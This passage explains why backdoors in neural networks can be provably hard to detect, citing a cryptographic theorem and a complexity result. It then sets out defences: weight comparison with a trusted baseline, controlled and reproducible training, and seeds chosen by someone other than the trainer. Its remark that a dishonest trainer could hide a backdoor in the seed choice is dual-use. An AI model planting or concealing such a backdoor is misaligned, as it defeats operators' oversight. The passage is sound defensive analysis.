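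The theorem assumes that certain cryptographic problems are hard, as most experts believe they are. It covers only detectors with realistic computing power, so a search with unlimited computing power could still succeed. It also applies to a particular way of constructing the network. It doesn't prove that ordinary language models contain such backdoors or that every backdoor is undetectable, and many simpler ones may be easy to find.

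Wurm's own result addresses a different question, which is whether a given network has any trigger at all within a finite set of possible values. A checker has to consider each possible trigger and determine whether it works on all the relevant inputs. Wurm proves that this problem is one complexity level harder than checking whether small changes to an input can alter the output. Unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong, no method can solve it with a manageable number of those simpler checks. Unlike the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues, this result needs no cryptographic assumption, but it describes only the hardest cases.

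Neither result affects a bitwise comparison. If the old version is trustworthy and only one matrix has changed, any new backdoor must depend on that matrix, and the operator can rule out a new backdoor by restoring the old values. The theorem neither shows nor rules out that an undetectable backdoor could fit into a change to one matrix or a rank-8 adapter. But comparing later versions with the approved baseline won't reveal a backdoor that the baseline already contains.

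The operator can still make a backdoor harder to plant by controlling who trains the model, keeping the training data, and having a second team repeat the training of a small update from the same starting point. The results can match exactly only if both teams use the same data, software and random numbers, and hardware that rounds in the same way. Someone other than the trainer should choose the random numbers, because a dishonest trainer could otherwise hide a backdoor in that choice and the repeated run would reproduce it.
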